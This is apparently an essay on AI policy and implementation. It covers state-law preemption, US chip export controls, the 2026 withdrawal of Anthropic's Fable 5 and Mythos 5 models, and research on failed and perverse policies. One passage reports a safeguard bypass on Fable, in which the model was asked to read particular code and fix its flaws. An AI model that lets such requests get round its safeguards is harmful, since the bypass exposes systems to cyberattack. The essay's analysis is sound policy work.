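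The Trump administration then tried something similar without a new law. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, created a task force in the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court. It also used broadband money to discourage such laws, a form of conversion, by making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money left over in the BEAD programme once networks are paid for.

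In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national AI standard. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation power* (2026) reports that the plan would let states enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, but not regulate how companies develop AI. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law.

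Political pressure may have had more effect than these legal arguments. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the leader of the state senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it did not pass the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It cannot be proved that the letter caused this, but the bill failed without a court ruling or an act of Congress.

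Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have made the most detailed proposals to limit state AI laws. Their June 2026 draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and pay for an independent audit every six months. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

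A ban of this kind could repeat what happened under ERISA, with states unable to respond to a new risk and Congress unable to agree on a response. The June draft limited that danger, because both the freeze and the developers' duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Fiefia thinks even that is too long, and told a debate in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI," as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued at the same event that conflicting state rules particularly burden small companies and may drive some services out of a state.

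Congress had passed no law overriding state AI laws by early December 2026, and the November elections made a broad one less likely. Democrats won both chambers and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and may go ahead without Obernolte. But Trump wants a "minimally burdensome" standard and could veto a stricter one, which would leave the state laws in place. Democrats will have 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

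Trahan's approach, known as floor pre-emption, would let states update their laws as AI changes, but only to make them stricter. It may not be clear which law is stricter. Suppose the federal law gave developers 15 days to report any theft of a model's weights, while a state gave them 72 hours but required a report only if someone had been injured. The state's deadline would be shorter, but the federal law would reveal more thefts, so a court would have to decide whether the state's law was strict enough to stand.

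## When does a policy do the opposite of what was intended?

When a policy drifts or legislators repeal it, people still have roughly the problem they had before. A perverse effect makes that problem worse, as would happen if the dam rule drove owners to abandon their dams.

### Why people misjudge the results

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why people so often fail to foresee what their actions will do. They may lack the knowledge to predict the result, or they may make an error, often by assuming that something that worked before will work again. They may want an immediate result so badly that they ignore later ones. Their basic values may demand an action regardless of its consequences. A public prediction can also change the behaviour it describes. Merton's example was Karl Marx's prediction that workers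 would grow poorer as wealth became concentrated, which encouraged workers to organise and so helped prevent this. *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists complexity as a separate cause from ignorance.

Merton pointed out that unforeseen results can be welcome. Sieber's *Fatal Remedies* (1981) deals only with interventions that work against their own goals, and lists seven ways this happens.

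| Mechanism | What happens | With the dam rule |
|---|---|---|
| Functional disruption | The policy removes something useful | Owners clear plants so that inspectors can see the dam, and the bare soil erodes |
| Exploitation | Somebody uses the policy for a contrary purpose | An owner uses a passed inspection to get permission to store more water |
| Goal displacement | A procedure or measure replaces the goal | Engineers chase their inspection target and ignore urgent warnings |
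| Provocation | The policy arouses hostility | Angry owners stop reporting leaks they used to mention voluntarily |
| Classification | A label changes how people behave | Owners neglect dams that the agency calls "low risk" |
| Overcommitment | The policy promises more than its resources allow | Two engineers try to inspect every dam and miss the worst defects |
| Placation | A reassuring measure replaces a real remedy | Families build houses below a dam because the law makes it seem safe |

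People can easily explain a reversal in these terms after it happens, and they can almost as easily imagine a reversal that never happened. A reversal also doesn't prove that the idea behind a policy was wrong. The criminologist Peter Grabosky, for example, attributes some harmful results of crime prevention to poor planning and implementation.

### One day a week without a car

In November 1989 Mexico City banned most drivers from using their cars on one weekday each week, to reduce air pollution. The last digit of the number plate determined the day. But a family could buy a second car that was banned on a different day, and drive every day.

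Suppose 100 households each have one car and used to drive it every weekday. Some now buy a second car and drive both whenever the rules allow. Each of these households has two cars on the road on three weekdays and one on the other two, an average of 1.6 cars a day.

| Households that buy a second car | Average cars on the road each weekday | Effect on traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | Full benefit |
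| 10 | 88 | An offset cancels 40% of the benefit |
| 25 | 100 | An offset cancels all of it |
| 40 | 112 | Perverse effect |

An offset cancels some or all of a policy's benefit, while a perverse effect leaves the original problem worse than it would have been without the policy. A side effect is a change in something other than the original problem, such as the money families spend on second cars. The outcome also depends on how much the second cars pollute. If they pollute twice as much as the first cars, pollution returns to its old level once about 13 households buy one.

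Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City*, used hourly readings from the city's monitoring stations to look for a sudden change in several pollutants when the ban began. He allowed for the weather, the season and gradual trends. The city's population and economy were also changing, but too slowly to cause a sharp break on one day in November. If the ban had taken a fifth of the traffic off the roads, it should have caused one.

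Davis found no evidence that the ban reduced any pollutant, however he did the calculation. The number of vehicles in circulation rose, and the mix shifted towards more polluting ones. This suggests that drivers got round the ban by obtaining extra cars, many of them old.

The ban therefore had a perverse effect on the number of cars, but Davis's result for air quality fits a complete offset better, because he found no improvement rather than a worsening. However, his method is better at detecting a sudden change than one that builds up as families save for a second car. *The Effect of Transport Policies on Car Use* (Gallego, Montero and Salas, 2013) allowed for slower adjustment and concluded that the ban eventually led to more pollution.

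The city extended the ban to Saturdays in 2008, expecting to cut pollution by around 15%. Davis studied this change too and found little evidence that it improved the air, according to Quartz. According to the same article, strict rules on vehicles helped Mexico City lose the title of the world's most polluted city, which the United Nations gave it in 1992. Both claims can be true because the city also had other rules, including emissions standards for new cars. Someone who compared the air in 1992 with the air today could easily credit the driving ban with the effects of all these rules.

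### Perversity as a stock argument

The economist Albert Hirschman warned in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991) against assuming too readily that policies backfire. He found that opponents of the French Revolution, universal suffrage and the welfare state had all argued that these changes would achieve the opposite of their aims. This argument lets people oppose a reform while claiming to share its goal. Hirschman accepted that some policies do backfire, but thought that part of the intended benefit usually survives. He also criticised reformers for using stock arguments of their own.

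Murray (1986) claims in *The Constraints on Helping* that general laws explain why social programmes "not only do not but cannot produce the intended effects". Hirschman distrusted this kind of argument. No list of failed programmes could establish Murray's claim, since one success would refute it.

Some programmes hurt the people they are supposed to help. In the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in 1939, organisers paired similar boys and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would receive several years of counselling and other help. The criminologist Joan McCord traced them three decades later and found that the boys who had received help were more likely to have had a bad outcome, such as a serious conviction, alcoholism or an early death. Without the other boys for comparison, researchers might have blamed these outcomes on difficult childhoods.

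McCord (2003) cites evidence that researchers are more likely to publish favourable results, and suspects that people keep quiet about harm because they fear that reporting it would discredit all social programmes. Academic journals may therefore report too few perverse effects, while politicians may allege them too often.

Testing whether a policy backfired means comparing what happened under it with what would have happened without it. Davis compared the ban with the period just before it, and McCord compared the treated boys with those whom a coin toss had excluded from the program. Such a comparison is far harder to make when a policy applies to a whole country at once and much else is changing.

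### American controls on AI chips

The United States began restricting China's access to AI chips in October 2022. The Commerce Department said China could use advanced computing to develop weapons and modernise its armed forces. American officials also wanted to keep as large a lead in the technology as possible. Judged by those aims, the controls would have a perverse effect if they left China with more computing power for AI, or better AI, than it would have had under free trade.

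| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The department requires licences to send China the most powerful AI chips and the tools to make advanced chips |
| October 2023 | It changes the technical limits to cover chips that Nvidia had redesigned |
| December 2024 | It restricts the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | President Biden's administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with limits for most of the world |
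| April to July 2025 | President Trump's administration demands licences for another redesigned chip, the H20, then agrees to grant them |
| May 2025 | It rescinds the Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | It starts to consider licences for much more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case |

After the Diffusion Rule ended, the administration promised a replacement. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possibilities as different as a stricter worldwide licensing system and targeted controls on places where smugglers operate. This uncertainty affects the evidence because buyers stock up early when they expect tighter rules and may wait when they expect looser ones.

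The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and how fast they could exchange data. Nvidia redesigned its chips to keep the computing speed but exchange data more slowly, which made them legal to sell. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of these slower chips, called H800s, to train its V3 model in 2024. The department closed this gap in 2023, and Nvidia responded with the H20. The H20 has only about 15% of the peak computing speed of Nvidia's H100 but moves data in and out of memory faster, which makes it useful for running trained models.

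Other chips arrived illegally. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. The estimate ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, so smuggling could have been either a minor or a major source of supply.

The controls seem to have slowed China down. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. China is also still short of computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same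 work.

The main evidence on the other side is the growth of China's own chip industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese rivals energy and government support. Huang is not neutral, because Nvidia wants to sell in China, but a ban on imports does create customers for local producers. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

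A growing domestic industry is not by itself a perverse effect. Suppose that without controls China would import 100 units of computing power a year and make 10. With controls it imports 30, smuggles in 10 and makes 25. The controls have more than doubled domestic production, yet China has 65 units instead of 110. The controls would leave China with more computing power only if domestic production exceeded 70 units. Horinger's size suggests that China was still well short of that point in late 2026, though a comparison of two sites cannot show how much computing power each country has.

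It is harder to tell how much of this the controls caused. China set up a large state fund for chipmaking in 2014, and Huawei launched an AI chip in 2019, so the industry would have grown anyway. In 2025, when Washington was willing to allow sales of the H20, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, which also helped Huawei. And some of Huawei's apparently domestic chips relied on foreign manufacturing. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, reported in 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million components for them, after Huawei ordered through front companies.

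The quality of Chinese models is an even less reliable guide to the effect of the controls. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were only some months behind the leading American ones, a much smaller gap than the one in computing power. Scarcity may have forced Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods, which would offset some of the controls' effect. But engineers everywhere want to save computation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities by systematically querying them. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes. Controls could also slow China for several years and still leave it with a stronger industry in the 2030s, so an assessment in 2026 can only cover their early effects.

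### A voluntary framework and a compulsory withdrawal

In June 2026 the Trump administration said a new order gave it no power to license AI models, but ten days later it required a licence for two models.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it as a measure to promote innovation and strengthen cybersecurity. The text itself, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design two things. One was a classified test of models' abilities in cyberattack and defence, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which are "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could:

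- ask whether a model was covered,
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and
- choose those partners together with the government.

The order adds that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. That disclaimer applies only to the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves the powers that other laws give to government departments, such as the Commerce Department's existing power to control exports.

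On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards, to the public. Mythos was available only to selected organisations. On 12 June Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The public could not use Fable again for 19 days.

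### The government's account and Anthropic's

Two White House officials gave the government's side anonymously in The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*. They said the administration had approved 111 organisations for early access to Mythos, then learned that about 50 more already had it. They said Anthropic took days to name them, and that one was a South Korean telecommunications company suspected of ties to China. Then Amazon reported a weakness in Fable's safeguards. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* describes how senior officials spent a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and quotes an official who called the controls "a last resort". In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Fox Business journalist Edward Lawrence (2026) reports that another senior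 official blamed the company's "recklessness".

A person close to Anthropic told the newspaper that the company had not withheld the partner's name and had quickly ended its access. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read particular code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could do the same, and that withdrawing every model with such a narrow weakness would halt nearly all releases. But it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

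The officials described two worries, and an export control suits only one of them. Limiting foreign access makes sense if the worry is that the wrong foreign company has Mythos. It makes less sense if the worry is a weakness in Fable, because an American criminal could exploit it just as well. The government never published its technical evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how dangerous the weakness was.

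The legal basis was also doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners of every nationality. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but Fable users see only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The government might have argued that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. Its legal basis would have been clearer if it had kept the AI Diffusion Rule, which was to create an export category for model weights. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, and the government withdrew the controls a week later.

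### Did this create a licensing system?

Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare. He had already made the case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the Center for American Progress. On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. In early July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a wide release. Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that the steps together do, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

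The Center for American Progress generally opposes Trump, but other critics have reached a similar conclusion. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the outcome "the worst version" of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release. Exporting the models did require a license for 19 days. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, he announced that "a license is no longer required", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

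But Conner is generalising from two cases. The government ordered Anthropic to act but only made a request to OpenAI, and nobody knows what the government would have done if OpenAI had refused. A normal licensing system also has published conditions that any company can try to meet, whereas Anthropic negotiated its conditions in private. It agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos remained limited to approved American organisations.

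The executive order probably did not cause the withdrawal, so the withdrawal was probably not a perverse effect of the order. Officials began worrying about Mythos before the order or at about the same time, and the export law already existed, so the department could have sent the same letter without the order. The withdrawal is closer to conversion, because officials used export law for a new purpose. This reversed the order's promise of voluntary cooperation, but it may have served the order's stated purpose of security.

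The withdrawal could itself have had perverse effects. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American models could help Chinese competitors. Developers might also become slower to tell the government about weaknesses if they could lose a product by doing so. Both effects are plausible, but no one has published a measurement of either.

### What remains undisclosed

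The White House announced in early August that the framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but that the administration would not publish the framework. The framework itself was not classified, although the tests and the thresholds for covered models were.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents in September under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One is the seven-page framework. The government withheld it partly under the exemption for classified national security information, so either officials had classified at least some of it since August or the earlier description was wrong. A May draft of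 the executive order is the only record said to cover the framework's legal authority. In the other 28, the government tells AI companies which partners may have early access to a model. The earliest is from 25 June, so the government was already clearing partners more than a month before the framework was complete.

The public therefore does not know what the framework requires, which models it covers, which companies take part or what happens to one that declines. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable's safeguards before release.

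Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a test of hacking ability could help developers train models to pass it or show attackers what to try. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes publishing the thresholds but keeping the test methods secret. Export rules have worked this way for decades. They published which encryption key lengths needed a licence, so companies could work out their duties without knowing how the government assessed a product.

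The government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (since renamed CAISSI), has become less open too. It has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent director, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

The administration has been more open about its later AI accord with six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The accord is also voluntary, but outsiders can at least check whether the companies announce these steps on time.

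## How often do policies fail, and is every gap a failure?

Researchers tend to study striking failures, such as the Oakland project, which can make policies seem to fail far more often than they do. Suppose a government runs 1,000 programmes and 200 of them fail. If researchers write up one in ten failures but only one in a hundred successes, they will produce 20 studies of failures and 8 of successes. Failures then make up 71% of the studies but only 20% of the programmes. Early implementation research had this bias, and Hupe's *What Happens on the Ground* quotes another scholar who called the field "misery research".

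Andrews (2018), in *Public Policy Failure*, makes the same complaint about two later works, Marianna Fotaki's article "Why Do Public Policies Fail So Often?" and Peter Schuck's book *Why Government Fails So Often*. Both use only a limited number of cases, so neither can establish how often policies fail. Estimating a failure rate requires a sample that includes successes.

### Finished projects and lasting results

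Andrews found such a sample at the World Bank, which publishes ratings of its projects whether or not they go well. He examined 416 projects in over 80 countries, rated between 2016 and 2018. The main rating covers whether a project's objectives were relevant, whether it met them and how efficiently it did so. On this rating, 24% were unsatisfactory to some degree. A second rating covers the risk that the results will not last or will never arrive. Of the 387 projects with this rating, 51% were at significant or high risk.

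A project to prepare the Pakistani province of Balochistan for natural disasters did well on the first rating and badly on the second. It met or exceeded 17 of its output targets and missed three. Staff trained instructors, prepared 10,000 sets of teaching materials and set up two emergency stockpiles. The evaluators called the project satisfactory but doubted that the provincial government would maintain the new information system or create the permanent jobs the work needed.

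*Successful Failure in Public Policy Work* (Andrews, 2021) repeated the exercise with 999 projects. This time 74% were at least moderately satisfactory, but evaluators saw a low or negligible risk to lasting results in only 9%. Andrews calls the typical project a "successful failure", meaning it delivers enough to look like a success but does not solve the problem. One of his examples from outside the bank is France's electronic health records system. The government passed a law in 2004 and had a working computer system in 2011, but in 2018 coverage was still less than a fifth of the 2012 goal. He thinks officials prefer work they can finish and control, because they get credit for it and can blame others for what happens later.

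Andrews puts the share of successful failures at up to 65%, which is more than his evidence supports. That figure includes satisfactory projects with only a moderate risk, which is not a prediction of failure. If we count only satisfactory projects with a significant or high risk, the published totals imply a share between 22% and 48%. Even this range rests on forecasts that evaluators made when the projects closed, and nobody in the study checked years later what had happened.

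The more favourable rating has weaknesses too. A project's own staff propose it, and the bank's independent evaluators check most of these proposals by reviewing documents. Modest targets are also easier to meet. Most of these projects built or bought something in a developing country, so the rates may not apply to a law that regulates powerful companies.

### Do parties keep their promises?

In 31 of the 33 countries covered by an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their election promises. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) compared over 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries with what governments later did. Parties that entered government at least partly fulfilled a clear majority of their pledges. In some cases the rate was well above 80%, while for the party of the American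 president it averaged just over 60%.

An earlier manuscript of the study, by Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), gives exact counts for a slightly smaller sample. Governing parties at least partly fulfilled 59% of 8,547 pledges. The rate was 86% for British parties, which governed alone with a majority, and lowest in Ireland, Bulgaria, Austria and Italy.

These figures somewhat overstate how well parties keep their promises. A party that promised to cut a tax from 20% to 15%, and cut it only to 17.5%, would count as having partly fulfilled its pledge. Pledges to leave things as they were are easier to keep, and without them the overall rate falls from 59% to 56%. Some pledges would also have been fulfilled whoever won. German opposition parties saw 45% of their pledges at least partly fulfilled. The study also leaves out promises too vague to test, such as a promise that the government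 will show "respect for families".

The odds that a party would fulfil a pledge were about a third as high in a majority coalition as in a single-party majority government. This fits the idea that partners with a veto weaken proposals. But the ideological distance between partners, which is central to Tsebelis's theory, made no detectable difference. Parties that governed alone without a majority were about as likely to fulfil their pledges as parties that governed alone with a majority.

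### Rossi's iron law

A government can deliver a policy as promised and still achieve nothing. The sociologist Peter Rossi spent two decades evaluating American social programmes and summed up the results in an "iron law". *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules* (Rossi, 1987) states that the expected net impact of any large social programme, compared with having no programme, is zero. Rossi added that better studies are more likely to find no effect, because weaker ones often fail to separate a programme's effect from improvements its clients would have made anyway.

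*Program Evaluation's Path to Greater Policy Relevance*, a later reassessment, describes Rossi's laws as humorous overstatement. Rossi himself listed exceptions, including old-age pensions, public health insurance and family planning clinics. He also proposed a "zinc law" that only programmes likely to fail get evaluated. For example, nobody had rigorously tested whether Social Security raises pensioners' incomes, because everyone could see that it did. Evaluations may therefore overrepresent doubtful programmes, much as case studies overrepresent failures.

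Later evidence is only slightly more encouraging. Vital City's *When ‘Can’t Miss’ Programs Fail* cites a review of the ten most recent randomised trials of large federal social programmes at the time. Nine found weak or no positive effects, and the tenth found a modest one. In *2020 Rossi Award Lecture*, Brown (2023) considers the iron law somewhat overstated, but concludes that failures still far outnumber successes and that the benefits are rarely large.

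Some of these programmes may have had effects that the researchers could not detect. Suppose a training course raises the share of people in work from 50% to 53%. A trial with 500 people who take the course and 500 who don't would detect the improvement only about one time in six. Researchers would need over 4,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Rossi himself warned that evaluators often planned studies too small to detect the effects the programmes were likely to have.

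Some programmes would have failed even with better administration. Rossi traced failures to misunderstanding the problem, choosing the wrong remedy and delivering it poorly. According to Vital City's article, some model programmes produced no detectable benefit even though their managers paid close attention to delivery. In those cases, officials may have faithfully carried out a flawed design.

### Why the figures do not conflict

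| Stage | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Pledges that governing parties at least partly fulfilled (Thomson and colleagues) | 59% |
| Delivery | World Bank projects rated at least moderately satisfactory (Andrews) | 74% |
| Expected lasting effect | World Bank projects with a low or negligible risk to their results (Andrews) | 9% |
| Measured effect | Large federal programmes with a meaningful benefit in a randomised trial (Vital City) | 1 in 10 |

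Suppose a party promises to train 100,000 unemployed people. It wins the election and pays for the courses, and 95,000 people finish them. Researchers then find that these people are no more likely to have a job than similar people who never took a course. The party has kept its promise and the training agency has done its work, but the policy has had no effect on unemployment.

The boundary between the first two stages is rough, because fulfilling a pledge often takes some delivery as well as a law. Multiplying the percentages would not give a valid overall success rate, because they come from different countries and kinds of policy. They do suggest that governments finish what they start more often than the case studies imply, and that finishing a policy is weak evidence that it solved the problem.

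### Commitments on AI in 135 countries

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest count for AI, covering public evidence from 135 countries and territories between November 2023 and September 2025. It found some commitment to responsible AI from 128 governments, but the average score was only about 35 out of 100.

In each country, the researchers examined 17 policy topics, such as children's rights, safety and public procurement. For each topic, they looked for a framework (a law, strategy or guideline) and then for government action to carry it out. Where a framework existed, they found such action in 55% of cases overall and 45% in developing countries. On children's rights, for example, 55 countries had a framework and 27 showed evidence of carrying it out.

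A government did not have to do much to count as acting. The most common activity was holding training courses and workshops, which 70 countries did, while only 28 had set up an independent oversight body and 22 had a system for monitoring results. The 55% figure therefore probably overstates how many frameworks protect anyone, although the researchers relied on public evidence and will have missed some work that governments did not publicise.

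The overall score is harder to interpret. Policy accounts for 60% of it, civil society's involvement for 10%, and background conditions such as the rule of law for 30%. Governments then lose points if credible reports link them to dangerous uses of AI, such as biometric surveillance. Kosovo scored 0 for policy, 3.08 for civil society and 60.94 for background conditions. Its overall score of 18.59 is higher than those of 32 other countries, even though the researchers found no AI policy there.

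A count of enforceable rules also overstates how widespread they are. Adams and colleagues recorded 76 cases of a country gaining binding rules on a topic since their previous edition. The EU's AI Act accounts for 51 of these because they count it separately for each member state and topic. Most of the Act's duties on high-risk systems had not taken effect by the end of the period the data cover, and the Digital Omnibus has since postponed them. The index also provides little information about catastrophic risk, since most of its topics concern rights, work and public services, and it does not assess what AI companies do.

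### Is a departure from the plan a failure?

Measures like these usually compare what happened with what was planned or promised. Giandomenico Majone and Aaron Wildavsky objected to this standard in "Implementation as Evolution", a chapter in a later edition of Wildavsky's book on Oakland. They argued that nobody can foresee all the obstacles to a policy when it is adopted, so the people who carry it out should correct the plan as they discover them, and sometimes reconsider its goals. On this view, if a policy is carried out exactly as written, it might be because nobody learned anything along the way.

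Rossi describes an American experiment with housing subsidies that shows why a gap between plan and practice may not be a failure. The organisers offered poor families help with their rent if they moved to a home that met certain technical standards. Few families moved. The organisers had overlooked the cost of moving, which used up most of the benefit, and many families were content with homes that failed the standards. A local official who ignored the rules and helped families stay where they were would have widened the gap, but might have done more good.

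Hupe criticises the method of top-down studies that count every departure from the official goals as a deficit. Such studies will find deficits almost everywhere, since hardly any policy turns out exactly as written. Hupe describes an alternative in which researchers compare many offices and try to explain why their results differ, treating the official goals as one of several possible influences.

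Suppose ten district offices enforce the dam rule, and owners repair between 20% and 90% of serious defects, depending on the office. A study of the deficit would report that the average falls short of 100%. Comparing the offices could reveal that the best ones visit owners in person, which is more useful for improving the others. But the comparison cannot show whether even 90% is enough to protect the people downstream. Judging that still requires a goal, so Hupe's alternative adds to the older question without replacing it.

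### When the lesson comes too late

To learn from implementation, officials need some sign when a change was a mistake. If a training course stops working, they can find out within a year or two and try something else. But if a change weakens a rule against a rare catastrophe, they may not find out until the catastrophe happens.

Suppose a safeguard at a laboratory cuts the chance of a disastrous leak from 1% a year to 0.1%. Managers find it expensive and drop it. They then have a 90% chance of ten years without a disaster, compared with 99% if they had kept it. After ten quiet years they would probably feel reassured, but they would have learned almost nothing about whether they were right. They would be most likely to discover their mistake through the kind of leak the safeguard was meant to prevent.

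Near misses can give an earlier warning. If small leaks are 50 times as common as disastrous ones and have the same causes, the laboratory can expect five small leaks in ten years without the safeguard and one every twenty years with it. Managers who record small leaks could discover their mistake in time. SB 53 defines a reportable theft narrowly, so regulators miss some evidence of this kind.

The argument about rare catastrophes is a reason to be more careful about removing protection than about adding it, since unnecessary protection costs money, while a missing safeguard may lead to far greater losses before anyone notices. It does not prove that the original plan was right. The people who wrote the plan had no more experience of the catastrophe than the officials who changed it, and they may have chosen the wrong safeguard.

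### When does local adaptation help?

Adaptation is most useful when officials know something the designers did not, can see the results quickly and can reverse a mistake. Vital City's article argues that American rules on "evidence-based" programmes can discourage such adaptation. Once a programme has that label, its providers are often reluctant to change it, and governments may have to choose it over a strong local organisation. The article recommends giving some programmes more money after a disappointing trial, so that their managers can use the findings to improve them.

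But an apparently minor change can remove the part that made a policy work. In a trial in Baltimore, researchers gave released prisoners small payments for three months, and re-arrests fell by 8%. The federal government then tried the idea in Texas and Georgia through state employment agencies. The agencies paid people only while they were unemployed, because they handled other benefits that way and not because of anything they had learned about prisoners. This discouraged the former prisoners from working, and the reduction in re-arrests disappeared.

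It also matters who is harmed when one office carries out a policy badly. A bad training centre mostly harms its own students, and other centres can learn from it, but a dangerous laboratory can harm people everywhere. Suppose 49 laboratories each have a 0.01% yearly chance of a disastrous leak, and one, which has relaxed the rules, has a 2% chance. That one laboratory accounts for about four-fifths of the total risk. Letting each laboratory adapt the rules would therefore be a poor way to find out which version is safest.

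Even a strict rule can leave some choices to local officials. The dam agency could safely let its engineers decide whether to inspect before or after the spring floods, because they know the rivers and can change the date next year. Letting them decide whether to test the internal drains would be riskier, because a dam with bad drains may look sound for years before it bursts.

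## Which AI risk policies could be adopted and carried out?

Some proposals for reducing AI risk depend on tests that nobody can yet perform, or on legal powers that no government has. Perry and Uuk called such options unactionable. An option can also be unactionable because it has no political opening, nobody can check compliance, or no organisation is able to do the work.

### Four obstacles

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of political openings in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He described three "streams" that mostly run separately: problems that have caught officials' attention, often after an accident; proposals that specialists have worked out, sometimes years before anyone wants them; and politics, which includes elections, changes of personnel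 and the public mood. A proposal has its best chance during the short periods when somebody can join all three, which Kingdon called policy windows.

In September 2026 the United States had a problem and several proposals, but not enough political support to pass one. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the situation after the attack on Hugging Face. The leaders of four AI companies agreed that development should slow down, and members of both parties had bills ready. But President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation, and the House had one week left before its election break. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats could push a bill through once they control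 both chambers in January, though the White House may resist. Kingdon's theory fits these events well, but a policy window is much easier to recognise after a law has passed than to predict.

A government also needs legal authority. When American officials stopped two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, they had to rely on export law, and their legal grounds were doubtful. A general power to block models would need an act of Congress.

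A rule may depend on a technique that nobody has invented. Legislators can forbid large training runs, but Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) reported in *Position* that there was no method for verifying whether a developer was training a large model.

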